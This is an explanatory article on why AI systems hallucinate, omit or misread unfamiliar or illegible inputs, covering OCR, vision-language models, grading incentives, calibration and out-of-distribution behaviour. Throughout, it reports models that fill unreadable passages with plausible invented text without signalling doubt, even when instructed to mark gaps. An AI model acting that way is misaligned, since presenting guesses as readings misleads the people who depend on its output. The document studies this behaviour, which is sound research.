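# Why AI systems fabricate, omit or misread information that is unfamiliar or unreadable to them

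## Unreadable and unfamiliar inputs, and three ways of getting them wrong

Many AI systems take in a document, photograph, recording or typed question and return text. Archivists use them to transcribe microfilm, and companies use them to process invoices and forms. When the input is damaged, missing or unlike anything in the system's training, the output is often still fluent and specific, but some of it may have no basis in the input. Researchers usually call plausible output that is false or unsupported a hallucination. In computer vision in the 2000s, the word had a positive sense, which was adding plausible detail to improve a low-resolution image, such as a picture of a face. Some computer scientists, including Mary Shaw, dislike the newer sense because it treats software as if it had a mind. The term is also imprecise because it covers both invented and altered content but excludes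 omissions.

### Unfamiliar input and illegible input

A system of this kind learns from training data, large collections of text and of images with captions or transcriptions. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers to bring its output closer to these examples, so patterns that are common in the data become likely in the output. The system's prior is this learned expectation before it processes a particular page.

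AI models' coverage of the world's writing is patchy. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 30 million text-reading samples from the developers' own collection for Qwen3-VL, a family of Chinese models that anyone can download. The developers added about 30 million synthetic samples to extend coverage by 29 languages beyond the dozen that the previous version handled. Unicode, the international standard for digital text, encodes 172 scripts.

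An out-of-distribution input differs markedly from the training data. An illegible input is one whose content the system cannot recover, because the input is damaged, the content is missing, or the system's own encoding lost the detail. A crisp page in a rare script is out of distribution, but anyone who knows the script can read it. A badly blurred page of English is illegible even though its letters are familiar. A sharper scan would make the English page readable, but the system would need more training data to read the rare script.

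Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026) tested both unfamiliar and hard-to-read text in *GlotOCR Bench*. They rendered real sentences in 158 scripts, each as a clean image and as an imitation of an aged document, and had fourteen models transcribe them. Every model transcribed more than three quarters of the Latin-script sentences with at most 5% of characters wrong. In the 148 scripts that are rarest on the web, the best models met that standard for only 7.7% of sentences. Simulated ageing did much less harm. It lowered GPT-4.1's Latin score by about 14% and olmOCR-2's by about 20%.

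Averaged over all scripts, 68.4% of the models' outputs were in a recognisable but wrong script, and only 6.0% were empty. Thaana, the script of the Maldives, could come out as Arabic, and Gujarati as Devanagari. One model, dots.ocr, returned nothing much more often, 42.1% of the time.

A blurred word is not always illegible in the sense used here. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) sets up two cases on scientific figures in which the blurred patches look much the same. In one, nothing else in the figure reveals the blurred label, so a truthful model should report that it cannot tell what the label is. In the other, the label can be inferred from the rest of the figure, for example from a matching colour, and a capable model should supply it.

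### Fabrication, omission and misreading

Suppose a system transcribes a landlord's letter. The letter has no date, but the transcription begins with "3 May 1987". This is fabrication, which means presenting something as read or known when nothing in the input or the facts supports it. The letter lists four tenants, but the transcription lists three and doesn't mark the gap. This is omission, or elision, which means losing content from the input without any indication. The rent is £415 in the letter but £450 in the transcription. This is misreading, which means replacing content in the input with something else. An extreme form of fabrication, called mirage, is a confident description of an image that nobody supplied.

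*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026), a study of microfilmed records from Uruguay's military dictatorship, draws a finer distinction between ordinary recognition errors and hallucinations. It counts a "c" printed for a faded "e" as a recognition error, and a word that fits the sentence but has no visual basis as a hallucination. A wrong letter usually leaves an odd spelling that an editor can catch, while a wrong word may leave no visible sign of a mistake. In these records, some models swapped one person's name for another's, or one country for another, and the sentences still read well.

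In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) distinguish filling in text when the visual evidence is gone from replacing a word that is plainly visible but improbable, such as transcribing "prbolem" as "problem". Correcting the spelling may help users of a search index, but in a legal exhibit it alters the evidence.

### From image to text

Most of the systems in these studies are vision-language models, which turn an image into internal codes and then write text about it, one piece at a time. A typical one has an image encoder, a language model and a connector between the two.

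The encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and computes a list of numbers, or code, for each. In Google's Gemma 3, an image of 896 by 896 pixels yields 4,096 patches, and averaging the codes of neighbouring patches leaves 256 codes, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Qwen2.5-VL merges adjacent patches in groups of four, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). The connector then converts the codes into the format that the language model uses for text. Language models process text as tokens, which are often fragments of words. Qwen2.5-VL places the image codes among the text tokens, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes.

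Then the writing starts. At each step the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image codes, the instructions and the text so far. The software picks one, often the likeliest, and the cycle repeats. For a transcription made of tokens y₁ to yₙ and an image I:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | I) = P(y₁ | I) × P(y₂ | y₁, I) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, I)

Every factor after the first depends on both the image and the words already written. After "Yours" at the end of a letter, "sincerely" is a likely next word even without any information from the image codes.

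Detail can disappear when the system encodes an image. If a dense page of 3,500 characters went into Gemma 3 as a single image, each code would have to stand for about fourteen characters. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model designed to pack a page into few codes. On ordinary English, its precision was 88% with the fewest codes they tried and 98% with the most. On pages of random letters, where context doesn't help, it was 20% and 62%. Some of the drop from ordinary English may come from the strangeness of random letters. But the number of codes made a large difference on equally sharp pages, so the system can fail to read parts of a page that a person can read.

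Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into machine-readable text. Older OCR engines, such as Tesseract, which Hewlett-Packard developed between 1984 and 1994, work mainly from the shapes of characters. *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* (Smith, 2007) describes how the engine traces the outlines of shapes on the page, groups them into lines and words, and compares short segments of each outline with stored prototypes of characters. Smith writes that Tesseract "contains relatively little linguistic analysis", though it does weigh the best dictionary word against the best raw string of characters. Its "confidence" score measures distance from a prototype and is not a probability. Later versions of Tesseract use a neural network that recognises whole lines.

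The difference in design shows in the errors. Lee and colleagues scrambled the inner letters of some words and printed them clearly. Restoring the normal spelling accounted for 59% of the errors that the vision-language model olmOCR-2 made on those words, but none of the errors made by Tesseract and a similar engine, docTR. It also accounted for none of the errors made by Gemini-3-Flash, another vision-language model, so the design does not make rewriting inevitable.

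Older engines are not reliably better. On random letters, Liang and colleagues found that one conventional system, PaddleOCR-v5, had a precision of about 90%, while another, MinerU, scored under 10% because it wrongly treated the whole page as a single box of text. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared conventional systems with vision-language models on printed books in Ancient Greek and Arabic. A conventional system trained on similar books did best, but Tesseract, another conventional system, did worse than most of the vision-language models. Only the vision-language models produced endless repetition, stray formatting code or the wrong alphabet. *Reading or Guessing?* also notes that linguistic expectations can improve recognition when they complement what is on the page.

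### Two surnames and Bayes' rule

How much should context count? Bayes' rule gives an exact answer when the probabilities are known. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) states it for vision:

P(W | I) = P(I | W) × P(W) / P(I)

W is a possible state of the world and I is the image. The prior, P(W), is the probability of W before the image is taken into account. The likelihood, P(I | W), is the probability of the image if W were true. The result is the posterior, P(W | I), which is the probability of W given the image.

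Suppose the surname on a form can only be Clark or Clerk. Clark is common, with a prior of 0.8, and Clerk is rare, with a prior of 0.2. The name on the page is Clerk.

| Image | Evidence for Clerk over Clark | Weight of Clerk against Clark | Probability of Clerk | Name printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 to 1 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 against 0.8 | 20 / 20.8 = 96% | Clerk |
| Blurred | 1.5 to 1 | 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 against 0.8 | 0.3 / 1.1 = 27% | Clark |
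| Blank | 1 to 1 | 0.2 against 0.8 | 20% | Clark |

Clark starts out four times as probable as Clerk, so the system prints Clerk only if the image favours it by more than 4 to 1. The blurred image correctly favours Clerk, raising its probability from 20% to 27%, but a system that prints only the most likely word discards that information. It prints "Clark" for the blurred page, for the blank page, and for a clean page that really does say Clark, where the probability is 99.8%. Someone who sees only the word "Clark" cannot tell how much the page contributed to it.

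Real models roughly follow this arithmetic. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four models a question with an image and a passage that supported different answers, such as a blue sky in the picture and a grey one in the text. They blurred the image, replaced words in the passage at random, and recorded which answer each model favoured and how strongly. They then fitted a formula that added the prior to the evidence from each source, with separate weights for image and text. It accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth's, when tested on combinations of damage not used in the fitting. With equal weights, as a strict reading of Bayes' rule would require, the figures fell to between 48% and 72%. The task was to choose between two sources, which is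 quite different from transcription, and the result describes the models' behaviour without showing that they compute such a sum internally.

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a system attaches 80% confidence to a set of answers and 80% of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. A system can be well calibrated without reading anything. If it receives a thousand blank forms, 800 of them from people called Clark, it can print "Clark" with 80% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated. To find out what the image contributed, researchers have to compare the probability of the output with and without the image, as Karamolegkou and colleagues did token by token. In the surname example, "Clark" has a probability of 73% with the blurred image and 80% with no image, so the system prints "Clark" even though the image made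 that name less likely.

Abstention means answering "I don't know" or marking a passage unreadable. The simplest method is to have the system abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it would print "Clerk" from the clean page and mark the other two unreadable. With a threshold of 75%, it would withhold the name on the blurred page (73%) but print one for the blank page (80%). A confidence threshold alone therefore does not guarantee that the output came from the input. Explicit instructions do not guarantee it either. Gardella and colleagues told models to mark unreadable text, but most still wrote plausible words for a patch of microfilm with nothing left to read.

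### The claim and four views of it

The disputed claim is that AI systems tend to fabricate, omit or misread information that is unfamiliar or unreadable to them, without any signal to the user. This challenges many people's presumption that a system with clean, well-formed output is rational and robust. A system is rational if its output follows the evidence and shows doubt where the evidence is thin. It is robust if moderate damage or novelty in the input does only moderate harm that a user can notice. The surname example shows how the two sides can fail to address each other's points. "Clark" is the best single guess from the blurred page, but it is also wrong, and nothing warns the person who relies on it.

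One view is that AI systems guess because training and testing reward a guess more than an admission of ignorance. Another is that they rely on their priors, so when the input contains little information, they fill the gap with whatever was common in training. Some critics go further and argue that these systems never work with truth or meaning, and that the same indifferent process produces their correct and incorrect outputs. Defenders respond that the systems are mostly rational readers, that their use of context corrects more errors than it causes, and that they are becoming more robust.

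## The view that systems guess because guessing is rewarded

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, sets out this view most fully. The researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers compare this to students bluffing in an exam because a blank answer is sure to earn nothing.

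On this view, learning from text leads a model to make errors of this kind, even if the text contains none. Later training then fails to remove them because the usual tests may award a point for a guess but never for "I don't know".

### Errors from learning to predict text

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to make it more useful, often by scoring its answers and reinforcing those that score well.

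Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors even if every statement in its training data is true. Their proof connects writing true statements to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem.

The plausible statements on a subject consist of a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. Suppose a test mixes statements from the training data, which are true, with an equal number picked at random from E. A language model can be used to tell them apart because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is classified as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise.

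Suppose the judge accepts a false statement. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

Now suppose the judge rejects some true statements, which make up 30% of the training data and so 15% of the quiz. The model gives each of them a probability of 1/|E| or less. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its own output will also consist of statements with such low probabilities. True statements can account for very little of that 30%, because there are few of them and each is so improbable. The rest must be errors, so the model's error rate is again about twice the judge's. Putting the two cases together gives the bound:

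err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the base model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of the quiz that the judge gets wrong. The model's error rate is at least twice the judge's, minus two corrections. One correction is the ratio of true to false statements. The other, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that clears the judge's cutoff and the share of the training data that does.

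If the judge is wrong on 10% of the quiz, the model is wrong in at least about 20% of what it writes. If nothing distinguishes the true statements from the false ones, the judge can do no better than chance, and the model's minimum error rate approaches 100%.

Both corrections are often small. For any person's birthday, 364 dates are wrong and one is right. Pretraining also tends to keep δ low, because a model with a large δ could predict text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training. A model that wrote only "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly and have a large δ.

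### Facts that appear once

Some statements are much harder to judge than others. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the same work, illustrates this with millions of pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to label them "cat" or "dog" because cats and dogs look different, but no algorithm can learn to label them with the pets' birthdays, because nothing in a photograph reveals the date. Similarly, language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but they can't work out an obscure person's birthday from patterns.

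Kalai and colleagues estimate the number of such errors from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The argument is about facts missing from the training data, not facts that models saw once and forgot. It uses a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training data mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people who appear only once. That share suggests that about 20% of any further mentions would probably be of people who are not in the data at all. Even a model that memorised all 1,000 mentions would have no information about those people's birthdays. If it gives dates for them as readily as the data does for others, about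 364 out of 365 will be wrong.

The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/|E_c| is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The term with N is about 12 points with a million examples, so even if δ is zero, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least only about 8%. With a billion examples, the term is half a point and the guaranteed rate is about 19%. The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses at the rest, with an error rate about equal to the singleton rate.

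The theorem assumes that people ask about each birthday as often as the training data mentions it. Someone who asks mostly about Einstein and other famous people will see fewer errors, and a genealogist will see more.

### Why later training leaves the errors in place

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. Under binary grading, a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing. A model that picks a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365, which is more than the zero it would get for abstaining. However unsure the model is, abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing. If two models differ only in that one guesses when unsure and the other admits it doesn't know, the one that guesses will rank higher.

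Kalai and colleagues checked how answers are graded in ten benchmarks, standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining. They include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions from dozens of fields). The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions still suggest a lower score for a reply that does not help the user (3 or 4) than for a fair reply that contains hallucinations (5 or 6).

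OpenAI's post shows that accuracy alone can hide how often a model answers wrongly. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The comparison is also some evidence against the idea that benchmarks must change before models can. OpenAI produced a model that guesses much less while binary grading was still the norm, and its accuracy was two points lower than o4-mini's.

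Because a benchmark only measures a model, this view must also explain how scoring affects training. According to OpenAI's post, accuracy scores motivate developers to build models that guess. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) describes a more direct link. In a common type of post-training, a program gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. A guess therefore never scores worse than an abstention, and the training strengthens whatever scores well. The paper adds that when people rate the answers instead, they may treat an abstention as unhelpful.

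### The proposed scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions to each question. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when c is greater than t, so a model does best by answering when its confidence exceeds the target and abstaining otherwise. The table applies this rule to an answer with 80% confidence and to the SimpleQA results of the two OpenAI models.

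| Target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | o4-mini, per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | −51 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −201 | −56 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −651 | −212 |

The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2. The SimpleQA scores are only an illustration, since nobody told the models about these penalties. Even so, a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0, higher than both models.

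India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose two further steps. The first is to state the target openly, because a single model can then be the best at every target. When the penalty is unstated, developers have to choose between answering more questions and making fewer errors. The second is to put the rule into the main benchmarks, because they think a few separate hallucination tests will have little influence while the best-known scores still reward guesses.

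### Obscure facts and unreadable pages

The theory best explains errors about obscure facts, where the question is clear and has one right answer, but the training data does not contain it. It fits damaged pages less well, because the missing information was on the page itself, and training data may not help recover it, however much there is.

Kalai and colleagues say little about unfamiliar inputs. They name out-of-distribution questions, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, as a source of error, but they prove nothing specific about them. Their discussion of poor models is more useful here. In the 1980s many systems chose each word using only the previous two. Such a system must treat "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way, because both end in "out of". If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind",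 and the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

An image encoder can cause the same problem. If it produces identical codes for "Clark" and "Clerk", and the names are equally common, a system that always prints one of them will be wrong half the time. The theory can therefore cover illegible inputs, but it assumes the information has been lost and does not show when an encoder will lose it.

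Binary grading could explain why a system prints something instead of marking a gap. This fits the microfilm tests by Gardella and colleagues, where most models filled gaps despite instructions to mark them. But binary grading does not explain which wrong answer a system prints, such as why Gujarati came out as Devanagari in the tests by Kargaran and colleagues, since any wrong script would score zero.

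Omission fits this view even less well. Kalai and colleagues regard leaving out doubtful details as one way to express uncertainty, which is reasonable in a biography but not in a transcription.

The scoring rule can also reward made-up text on unreadable pages. In the earlier surname example, a system given a blank form could print "Clark" and be right about the person's name 80% of the time. With a target of 0.75, that answer has an expected score of 0.2, so the system would be rewarded for filling in a name that nobody wrote. To prevent this, test writers would have to treat "blank" as the right answer and mark any name as wrong. For each damaged passage, they would also need to decide whether a reader could recover it.

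### Do models respond to penalties?

In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of the four researchers, described the work as "entirely theoretical". Several groups have since tested parts of it.

Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and science. They told the models that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, that they could abstain, and that they should maximise their score. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and the size of the penalty made almost no difference. As the penalty rose, their scores soon fell below what they would have scored by never answering. Models trained for long reasoning did no better.

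This result supports the idea that the habit of answering comes from training and that an instruction cannot easily override it. But it does not show that models have no sense of their own uncertainty or never act on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports tests of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that measured confidence by the probabilities the model gave to its answers. GPT-4o made far fewer errors when its confidence was high (the correlation between confidence and error rate was −0.97), and it abstained more when its confidence was low. At 77% confidence it was as likely to abstain as to answer, although the instructions stated no threshold.

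A system that maximised its score under binary grading would have a threshold of zero. GPT-4o's threshold of 77% matches what the proposed rule would set for a penalty of about 3.3 points per wrong answer, so binary grading cannot fully explain GPT-4o's behaviour. The two findings may still be compatible, because a model could have its own threshold and fail to adjust it when told of a penalty.

Changing the reward during training is a more direct test. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small model on the same logic puzzles and varied the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1 point, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, so it had learned to distinguish them to some extent. With a penalty of 20 points, it abstained on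 everything.

In a larger model trained on competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but it also raised abstentions from almost none to 34% and cut right answers from about 89% to 63%. The model lost about three right answers for every wrong one it avoided, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. These experiments are the best evidence for the view, because little except the reward changed between the runs. They also show that a penalty does not make a model abstain on exactly the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

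### Training one model to follow any target

Kalai and colleagues hoped that one model could adjust to whatever target the instructions state. The first attempt to train this behaviour failed. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the proposed wording and exact scoring rule to train a model with about four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They picked a random target for each training question. The model abstained more as training went on, but by about the same amount at every target, even at zero, where a guess could not lower its score.

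Wu and colleagues had more success when they trained the model to state its confidence next to its answer and used a separate rule to withhold answers whose confidence was below the target. They obtained the reward by averaging the scoring rule over all possible targets. With a stated confidence of p, a right answer scored 2p − p² and a wrong one scored −p². If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q, so the model gained nothing by overstating or understating its confidence. On hard mathematics problems, withholding the doubtful answers improved the model's ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5.

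The earlier failure seems to have come from a standard step in the training method, which He, He and colleagues (2026) identified in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. The method generates a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the spread of the scores. If half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong, the results are +1 and −1 whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9, because the division cancels out the size of the penalty. The penalty's size affects the results only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

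He and colleagues removed the division and, as training went on, scaled down the scores at high targets so that the largest penalties would not outweigh the rest. A single small model then responded clearly to the target. Over eight benchmarks, as the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it abstained on rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% in the instructions.

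The shortfall was worst on obscure facts. On a checked version of SimpleQA, the model's accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the target, compared with 39 for a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. It abstained more, which halved its losses under a version of the scoring rule, but it would have lost nothing by never answering. The training made the model answer less often without making it much better at choosing which questions to answer. He and colleagues suggest that on such tests the model mostly lacks the facts, so there are few questions it can answer correctly. Obscure facts are where the singleton argument is strongest, so a better reward may reduce guessing there mainly by making models abstain more often.

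OpenAI's post argues that it can be easier for a small model to identify questions it can't answer. A model that can't understand Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that understands a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Wu and colleagues' results are partly in line with this. On SimpleQA, their small model's stated confidence was about as well calibrated as that of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

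Other researchers accept that rewards encourage guessing but treat this as one cause among several. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) also list faulty data, the randomness that makes writing varied, and mathematical limits that they believe make hallucination inevitable. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point to another kind of reward in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. People who rate answers tend to prefer those that agree with them, so training on their ratings can favour agreement over accuracy.

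### Changes to the benchmarks

At least one prominent benchmark now penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and is scored from −100 to 100. According to Artificial Analysis, the testing company that runs it, right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and refusals leave it unchanged. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero.

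A model can have a low hallucination rate on this test without knowing much. In one edition of the results, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1%. That fits OpenAI's point about small models, but a model can also get a low rate by refusing nearly every question.

Kalai and colleagues had asked for changes to existing benchmarks, but AA-Omniscience is a new one. It is unclear whether any of the ten benchmarks they examined has changed its marking. However, AA-Omniscience does count towards a widely used overall ranking, the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis. Version 4.0 of the index included it beside Humanity's Last Exam and a version of GPQA. In version 5.0, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination 5%.

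## The view that systems fall back on their training when the input tells them little

On this view, when an input carries little usable information, a system's output moves towards the answer that did best on average in training. This can explain which wrong answer the system gives, whereas rewards can explain only why it guesses.

Researchers long expected neural networks to become erratic on inputs far from their training data and to give wrong answers with high confidence. A mathematical proof supports this expectation, but the proof does not fully apply to images.

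### Overconfidence far from the training data

The proof concerns classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 73%, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%.

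*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so it is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, each class score is a linear formula. A network has a finite number of on-off combinations, so they divide all possible inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own formulas.

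Now take an input x, multiply every number in it by α, and let α grow. The scaled input moves outwards along a straight line. A straight line cannot leave one of these regions and come back to it, so after a finite number of crossings the input stays in one region for good. From then on, the score of class k is:

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

Here v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. As α grows, the score of the class with the largest v_k · x rises further above the others, so its probability approaches 100%. This happens for almost every x, as long as no two classes have the same v_k in that region. A confidence threshold cannot catch such inputs, because confidence on them is close to 100%.

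Hein and colleagues checked this by scaling up images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, but 28 for one trained on photographs of house numbers.

However, pixels have a maximum brightness, so nobody can scale up a photograph indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. The results were milder on noise within the normal range of brightness. The digit classifier's confidence in its top class averaged 99% on digits and 46% on noise. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, averaged 95% on similar photographs and 83% on noise. With ten classes and no information, confidence should be 10%, so both networks were overconfident on noise, though less confident than on familiar images.

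Hein and colleagues fixed the problem for noise by training networks to give every class the same probability on noise images. The CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on these images fell to 10%, with no loss of accuracy on photographs. Its confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, it stayed at 76%. The training did not help with the unfamiliar images that most resembled the training data.

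### The optimal constant solution

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a regular pattern in how networks respond to unfamiliar inputs. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs usually become more alike and drift towards a single value. That value is close to the optimal constant solution, which is the best output for a network that has to give the same answer every time without seeing the input:

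f* = the f that minimises (1/N) × [L(f, y₁) + L(f, y₂) + … + L(f, y_N)]

N is the number of training examples, y₁ to y_N are their correct answers, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The inputs do not appear in the formula.

Suppose a network learns to read single digits and gives a probability for each, and all ten are equally common in its training data. If it had to give the same answer for every input, its best answer would be 10% for each digit. If 30% of the training digits were 1s, its best answer would give 1 a probability of 30%, just as the surname system starts from 80% for Clark.

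Suppose instead that the network predicts the reward for each possible action. Naming the right digit earns 1 point, naming a wrong one costs 4, and abstaining earns 0. Without seeing the image, any guess is worth:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

Abstaining scores 0, so it is the fallback. The penalty of 4 matches Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule for a confidence target of 0.8.

| What the network learns to output | Fallback with ten equally common digits | Result for an unreadable digit |
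|---|---|---|
| A probability for each digit | 10% for each | It names a digit anyway |
| One number, with squared error as the loss | 4.5, the average digit | It reports 4.5 |
| A reward for each digit and for abstaining | −3.5 for each digit, 0 for abstaining | It abstains |

Kang and colleagues ran this comparison with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and the same rewards. As they added noise to the images, the network that predicted rewards abstained more often. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because abstaining was never a correct answer in its training. The two approaches earned similar rewards on clean images, and the gap widened as the images became less familiar.

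The wider test covered eight datasets, including product reviews and photographs of objects, skin lesions and faces. Some unfamiliar inputs were natural, such as sketches given to a network trained on photographs, and others were images with artificial blur or noise. To measure unfamiliarity, Kang and colleagues trained a separate simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily this classifier could tell them apart, the closer the main network's outputs were to the optimal constant solution. This held for three kinds of loss and for two major network designs, convolutional networks and transformers.

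### Why the signal fades

A layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights and adds fixed terms, called biases. The weights respond strongly to the patterns that training inputs produce and weakly to most others, so an unfamiliar input weakens at each layer while the biases stay the same. If each of five layers passes on half as much of an unfamiliar signal as of a familiar one, and the two start equally strong, the unfamiliar signal ends up about 3% as strong as the familiar one.

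Kang and colleagues measured this fading in networks trained on digits and photographs. The signal in the later layers weakened as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs. They also computed what the networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero and only the biases remained, and this output closely matched the optimal constant solution. A proof for a simplified network suggests why. The bias in that network depends on the mix of correct answers among the training examples closest to the boundary between classes. If that mix resembles the training data as a whole, the bias reproduces the overall average.

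This finding is compatible with the overconfidence theorem. In the theorem, the signal grows with α until the fixed terms no longer matter, whereas in these experiments it shrank until the fixed terms were almost all that remained. A network's response to an unfamiliar input therefore depends on how strong a signal the input produces through the network's weights.

Two exceptions illustrate this. The first was adversarial digits, which are images of digits that somebody has altered slightly to mislead a network. Their signal was stronger than that of normal digits, and the outputs moved away from the fallback. The second was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the fallback, but scattering random black and white specks over them raised the estimates. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned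 to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Damage of this kind causes misreading because the system responds to it as content. A speck on a scanned invoice could have the same effect if it resembled a decimal point.

The networks were small by current standards, ranging from one with four layers to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers. The only one that processed text was DistilBERT, a compact text classifier. The text result is also weaker than the others, because the researchers enlarged the shift in the data by keeping only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified.

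### From equal probabilities to a specific answer

None of these networks writes text. A text generator's input also includes the words it has already written. If the image codes contain no information, the image drops out of the calculation and the words stay:

P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, I) becomes P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

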